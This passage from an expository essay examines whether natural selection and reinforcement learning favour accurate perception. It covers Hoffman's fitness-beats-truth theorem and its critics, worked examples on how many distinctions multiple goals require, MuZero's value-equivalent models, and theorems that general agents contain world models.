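Part of his case comes from simulated contests that he and his colleagues began publishing around 2010. Artificial animals compete for territories, and those that choose better leave more offspring. In a simplified version, each territory has between 0 and 100 units of water, and 50 is ideal, because less leaves the animal thirsty and more may drown it. The payoff is 50 at the ideal amount and falls by 1 for each unit above or below it. Each animal sees a territory as one of four colours, which stand for four equal ranges of water, from least to most, for the "truth" animal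 and four equal ranges of payoff for the "fitness" animal.

If all amounts of water are equally common and each animal picks whichever of two territories looks better to it, the fitness animal gets an average payoff of 32.8 and the truth animal gets 31.25. Both have two bits of information, but the truth animal uses one of them to tell too little water from too much, which doesn't affect the payoff. Over many generations, the fitness animal's descendants would take over the population.

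### The theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned this result into a theorem about two strategies. *Functional contextual implementation of an evolutionary, entropy-based, and embodied free energy framework* explains how they differ. The truth strategy works out which state of the world is most probable given the percept, then acts as if that state were certain. The fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced the percept, weighting each by its probability.

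Suppose an animal has to drink from one of two ponds:

| Pond | What the water may be | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% fresh (payoff 10), 40% poisoned (payoff 0) | 6 |
| Green | 55% muddy (payoff 6), 45% fresh (payoff 10) | 7.8 |

An agent using the truth strategy judges that the clear pond is fresh and the green one is muddy, so it chooses the clear pond and earns 6 on average. An agent using the fitness-only strategy chooses the green pond and earns 7.8.

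The theorem considers all possible payoffs and all possible starting probabilities for the states of the world. It says that the fitness-only strategy will drive the truth strategy to extinction in at least this proportion of them:

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

Here |X| is the number of different percepts the animal can have. With 5 percepts the proportion is at least a half, and with 101 it is at least 98%. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* gives the example of *Euglena*, a single-celled organism whose eyespot may allow it only two percepts. For *Euglena* the formula gives a minimum of −1, which every proportion exceeds, so the theorem doesn't narrow down the proportion.

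The truth strategy represents truth poorly because it treats a 60% chance as a certainty. An animal that gave the clear pond a 60% chance of being fresh would know more of the truth, and it would choose the green pond. The winning strategy uses these same probabilities to calculate its averages. Hoffman could answer that the animal itself needn't know them, because evolution can build in a preference for green ponds. That's possible, and it may be enough for an animal that only ever wants to drink. But such an animal does well because evolution has matched its preference to the real frequency of poison, and it gains nothing from a false picture of the ponds.

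The theorem also gives every possible set of payoffs equal weight. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) use a similar method to ask whether payoffs preserve structures in the world, such as the order from less to more. With three amounts of water and three levels of payoff, there are 27 ways to assign payoffs to amounts, and in 10 of them the payoff never falls as the water increases. With ten amounts and ten levels, there are ten billion ways, and fewer than one in 100,000 has this property. Prakash and colleagues prove that the proportion approaches zero as the numbers of amounts and levels grow, and conclude that natural selection almost surely doesn't shape perception to show such structures as they are.

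But in most of those ten billion cases the payoffs jump randomly from one amount to the next, so four litres of water might be excellent, five useless and six fairly good. Animals' bodies usually respond in similar ways to similar amounts. If only gradual changes in payoff are realistic, we can learn little about how real animals evolved from the proportion among all conceivable payoffs.

### Whether the argument undermines itself

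Hoffman's argument starts from the theory of evolution, which biologists support with observations of things such as finches, fossils and bacteria. If perception doesn't show us what these things are really like, it is hard to see how the observations can support the theory. The philosopher Jeffrey Bagwell argued in 2023 that Hoffman's scepticism defeats itself for this kind of reason.

Hoffman replies that he needs only the abstract logic of selection. If things make imperfect copies of themselves, the kinds that make more copies will become more common, whether or not they are made of DNA or exist in space. He adds that his theorem concerns perception, and that evolution may have given people reliable abilities in logic and mathematics even if their senses mislead them.

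This answers part of the objection. A theory can legitimately show that some of the assumptions people made in developing it were wrong. But the abstract logic doesn't imply that human eyes evolved by selection, or what kind of payoffs were involved; people had to find that out by looking. The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that nothing we see resembles reality. It doesn't undermine the weaker claim that animals' senses merge things that don't differ in their effects on fitness, which biologists could accept while still trusting their own observations of finches.

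### When the goal changes

In all these contests, the animal wants the same thing throughout its life. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that this assumption produces much of Hoffman's result. A person looking at a stick may want to know whether it will burn well or make a good weapon. A percept that meant only "good for burning" would be useless in a fight. And the stick doesn't look different when the person's goal changes.

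Berke and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations in which one fixed perceptual system had to serve a varying number of independent payoff functions. As in the earlier contests, selection rewarded only fitness. With a single payoff function, selection could favour percepts that represented only the payoff. As the number of functions increased, the difference between perceiving payoffs and perceiving the world disappeared, and the fittest systems represented the world accurately.

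The result depends on two assumptions: the goals are largely independent, and the perceptual system can't change to suit each one. The second is only roughly true of people, since participants in the orientation experiment got better at judging diagonal stripes when diagonals were rewarded more. But that took training, and people can't retrain their vision every time their goal changes, such as when someone gathering firewood meets a bear.

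### Eight kinds of driftwood

We can work out exactly how many distinctions a set of goals requires. Suppose each piece of driftwood on a beach either burns or doesn't, is strong or weak, and floats or sinks, and that the eight resulting kinds are equally common.

| What the beachcomber wants | Bits needed | Kinds she can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Firewood | 1 | 4 |
| Firewood and spears | 2 | 2 |
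| Firewood, spears and a raft | 3 | none |

If she wants only firewood, she needs one bit, and each percept covers four kinds of wood. If she has all three goals, she needs three bits, which identify the kind of wood completely. No single goal requires a complete description, but the three together do, because each depends on a different feature and no two kinds of wood agree on all three. After that, a new goal may require no new distinctions. If she decides to make torches, which have to be strong and burn, she can already tell which pieces to use.

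An agent with many goals may still need only one bit of information if those goals all depend on the same feature. Someone who wants wood for cooking, warmth and a signal fire only needs to know whether it burns. The description in the example is also complete only for its three features. If no goal depends on colour, the beachcomber may not know that some of the wood is red.

Now suppose her senses can carry only two bits about each piece. She has to judge each piece for all three purposes, and she loses 6 if she is wrong about whether it burns, 3 if she is wrong about whether it is strong and 1 if she is wrong about whether it floats. Her best plan is to use the two bits to tell whether the piece burns and whether it is strong, and to guess whether it floats. She'll guess wrong half the time, so she loses 0.5 per piece on average. Guessing about strength instead would lose her 1.5, and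 guessing about burning would lose her 3.

No scheme can improve on 0.5. With four percepts, she can have only four different sets of guesses about the three features, and each set is completely right for only one kind of wood. She will therefore make at least one mistake about each of the other four kinds. The least harmful mistake, the one about floating, has a loss of 1, so the average loss is at least 4/8 × 1 = 0.5.

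A raft builder with the opposite priorities would keep the distinction she gives up but lose one of hers. Like the forager and the painter with their mushrooms, the two know different things but don't contradict each other.

If her senses could adjust to a new goal each morning, one bit a day would be enough. She could look for firewood on Monday and timber for a raft on Tuesday. But her memories of Monday wouldn't help on Tuesday, because she would remember which pieces burn, not which ones float.

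Hoffman's critics can show by counting distinctions that serving many goals forces a perceptual system to distinguish different things, which makes its percepts more informative. Hoffman can still say that the percepts don't resemble the things perceived. An animal could hear a different musical note for each kind of driftwood in the example. The notes would give it three bits of information and let it serve all three goals, though driftwood doesn't resemble a musical note.

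### More things in the world

A real beach has many more than eight kinds of object. In *The evolution of lossy compression*, Marzen and DeDeo (2017) found that the capacity an animal needs doesn't always keep growing as its surroundings become richer.

Their model has N equally common states of the world. For each pair of states, they drew a random penalty for mistaking one for the other. The organism tries to minimize its average penalty plus the energy it uses for perception. That energy increases with the number of bits its senses carry. Its situation depends on how its tolerance for error compares with the smallest penalty for any confusion.

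If an organism can tolerate an average penalty above that minimum, the number of bits it needs levels off as N grows. Suppose the penalties follow an exponential distribution, in which small penalties are the most common and some are close to zero. An organism that accepts an average penalty of 1% of what it would suffer by guessing at random never needs more than about 6.6 bits, whereas identifying one thing among a billion would take about 30 bits.

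This is because harmless confusions increase at the same rate as the things themselves. About one confusion in 100 has a penalty below the 1% limit, so the organism can sort things into roughly 100 classes and safely treat the members of each class as the same. Choosing among 100 classes takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, whether each class has ten members or ten million. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to searching the web. As the web grows, each search finds more pages, but you don't need to type more words to find a satisfactory one.

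If every confusion carries a penalty and an organism must keep its average penalty below the smallest one, the number of bits it needs grows without limit as N grows. An organism that tolerates only half the smallest penalty eventually needs at least half a bit more every time N doubles. Marzen and DeDeo predict that where the world becomes more complex faster than senses become more efficient, animals will end up at the boundary between the two conditions, barely able to make the least important distinctions. They suggest that people with a growing circle of friends will barely be able to tell their least important friends apart.

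The prediction comes from mathematics and computer simulations, with no tests on animals. The levelling-off doesn't occur for a single continuous quantity like brightness if the penalty is the squared error, because widening the range of brightness then always requires more information. The model also leaves out the effort of processing sensory information.

The organism in this model has one set of penalties, as if it had one goal. If it had several, it could safely confuse two things only when confusing them was harmless for every goal. If each goal independently makes half of all confusions harmless, three goals leave one in eight harmless, and the organism needs about three bits, as the beachcomber did. Ten goals leave one in 1,024 and require about ten bits. An organism that tolerates some error can therefore live in a much richer world without better senses, but it needs better senses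 for each independent goal it adds.

### A program that learned what mattered for winning

Researchers can give an artificial agent a single goal and then examine what it has learned. In 2020 Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind described MuZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had used the rules of each game to look ahead, but MuZero had to learn its own model of what each move would lead to.

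*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of MuZero's model. The first converts the current position into a list of numbers called a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a move, and predicts the next latent state and the immediate reward. The third takes a latent state and estimates how promising each move is, along with the state's value, which is how much future reward to expect. MuZero chooses a move by using these parts to search through possible futures.

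During training, MuZero runs its model forward for several steps along a game it has already played and compares the rewards, values and moves it predicts with what happened. It never has to predict the next picture on the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that nothing in the training directly specifies what the next state should be. The latent states can be anything, as long as they lead to the right rewards, values and moves.

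Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) had a name for models that are good enough in this sense. They call a model value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same answers to a certain calculation, for a chosen set of ways of behaving and a chosen set of ways of valuing states. For a single action *a* in state *s*, the calculation is

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

This adds the immediate reward, r, to the average value of the states that may come next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

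For example, suppose a door leads to a library or a kitchen, each half the time. For an agent's current goal, being in the library is worth 4 and being in the kitchen is worth 6. The agent's model predicts that the door always leads to a hall, which is worth 5. Leaving out γ and any immediate reward, the true average value of going through the door is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. So the model gets this value right, even though it's wrong about where the door leads.

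Then the agent needs a knife. There is one in the kitchen, so for this goal the kitchen is worth 1 and the library and hall are worth 0. Going through the door is actually worth 0.5, but the model gives it a value of 0. An agent with only the first goal would never have discovered the mistake.

Grimm and colleagues proved that as the sets of behaviours and valuations grow, fewer models remain value equivalent, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. This generalises the driftwood example. But a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), considers a weaker requirement, that the model correctly predict the long-run reward from each way of behaving. Many models can meet that requirement even if it covers every possible way of behaving, because there is still only one kind of reward to predict. All of them are good enough for planning how to maximise that reward. The paper also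 shows, with some simplifications, that training a program the way MuZero was trained moves its model towards meeting this requirement for the program's own behaviour.

A model like this may not contain false beliefs. The model of the door is false only because we stipulated that one of its states means "the hall". MuZero's latent states have no such labels. If they predict rewards correctly, they contain no mistake by the only standard they were trained to meet.

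Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's models meet even that standard. They trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the reward from various ways of behaving, and compared the predictions with the true results. The models were generally not accurate enough to reliably evaluate a way of behaving, and they became less accurate the more it differed from the agent's usual behavior.

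These errors have a different source from the one in the door example. The agent's goal stayed the same, so the models were wrong about the rewards they were supposed to predict. This happened because MuZero's goal affects what evidence it collects. It mostly observes the results of moves it already rates highly, and has little evidence about anything else.

Errors like these can make a planner overestimate the plan it chooses. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0, and a model's estimates of their values are unbiased but off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. A planner that chooses the best-looking plan will therefore usually get less than it predicted, even though no wish has affected the estimates. MuZero partly avoids inaccurate estimates because its search favours moves that its learned policy already recommends. Jinke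 He and colleagues found that this keeps the search mostly among actions for which the model is more accurate.

### What an agent needs to know to achieve almost anything

MuZero's model could leave out a great deal because each agent had only one game to win. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

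The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see exactly which state it is in, and it always acts the same way in the same circumstances.
- Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

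The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that turning a key opens a stiff lock 70% of the time, and you want to know whether a robot has learned this. You tell it to press one of two buttons and then try the lock 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the lock opens at most *k* times, and if it presses the right one, it succeeds if the lock opens more than *k* times. You repeat this for every *k* from 0 to 100. The best choice is the right button for every *k* up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards, so where the robot switches reveals that it has learned the 70% figure, even if it can't report it.

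An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the theorem limits the error in the extracted figure to

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 with goals of up to 101 sub-goals, and about 0.02 with up to 1,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error with up to 101 sub-goals could be nearly five times P. A very capable agent could therefore still be badly wrong about how often a very unlikely event happens.

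Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no such model. Even if it chooses perfectly, nobody can recover the probabilities from its behaviour. This agent is like the chick, which can respond correctly to every call without knowing anything more about where grain comes from.

The method was tested on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents broke the assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. Even so, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

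For every action and every possible result, some of the theorem's goals are bets on how often that action has that result. An agent that does well on all the goals must therefore know every probability in the environment, and the theorem specifies how well it must know them. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the same knowledge from an agent whose many goals all depend on a few facts.

Richens and colleagues also say that the model is in the agent's behaviour as a whole. They don't show that the agent stores it in one place, uses it to plan or, in a philosopher's sense, knows it. But an agent with many goals has a practical reason to keep its facts in one place. Suppose you run ten errands that all use the same bridge, and the bridge collapses. With a map, you need to make only one change, but with a separate habit for each errand, you need to change all ten habits. A limited agent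 saves effort by keeping a description of the world that doesn't depend on its current errand, and this gives it some separation between facts and goals.

With a small change to the assumptions, the method recovers the agent's own picture of the world, even if that picture is wrong. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in reality. In the earlier example of the driver who crosses a patch of ice, an observer who can give him many destinations and assume that he tries to reach them sensibly will gradually learn from his choices which roads he thinks are icy.

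### Results from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. A partly random agent must still learn about its world, though the model an observer can extract from it is less accurate. The proof also works with far fewer goals than "every goal with up to *n* sub-goals".

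In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires only that the agent do well on average. One of his theorems concerns memory. For example, two corridors might end in identical rooms, each with a left door and a right door. After the first corridor, the left door opens 90% of the time and the right door 10%, and after the second it's the reverse. An agent that forgets which corridor it came through succeeds only 50% of the time instead of 90%, a relative shortfall of 44%. If one decision in ten is like this, forgetting produces an overall shortfall of at least 4.4%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must have some memory of which corridor it came through.

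Another of his results explains why an agent might need credences as well as plain beliefs. Suppose an agent only ever bets at even odds on whether something will happen. It will make the same bets whether the probability is 60% or 90%, so it can do well without knowing which. Now suppose it has to choose between winning if the event happens and entering a lottery whose known chance of winning varies from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. If it prefers the event to the 85% lottery but not to the 95% one, its credence must be between 85% and 95%. Likewise, in Jeffrey's polio vaccine example, a vet who treats only monkeys could manage with "safe" or "not safe", but someone who also treats children would need the probability that it's safe.

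Nayebi stresses that an agent has to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about a more restricted kind of agent. If it can reliably achieve a certain set of results, it must model the actions that produce them, but it need not model everything else. They used a language model to predict the results of a robot arm's actions in simulated tabletop tasks. Planning worked better when they restricted the predictions to actions that were likely to succeed, such as picking up a block within the arm's reach, than when they tried to predict everything.

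Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that no realistic agent is general in the sense that the original theorem requires. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses each action from its current state and goal alone will always do far worse than the best possible agent on some long enough goal. They therefore ask which parts of its environment an agent has learned. They can check whether it has a particular probability right by giving it goals that depend only on that probability, though they need to know the true value. An agent may pass this test for some parts of its world and still have what they call a "completely wrong model" of parts that don't affect its success.

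People with different jobs tend to have accurate beliefs about different things. A taxi driver may know every one-way street in a town but be wrong about where the sewers run, while a sewer engineer may know the sewers but not the one-way streets. Where their work tests the same facts, though, it pushes them towards the same distinctions. Both need to know which streets flood when it rains, so if they are good at their jobs, they will name the same streets. Nayebi proves a version of this for agents whose shortfall on a shared set of tasks approaches zero. If neither agent makes distinctions that the tasks don't require, their memories must sort situations in the same way, even if they use different labels.
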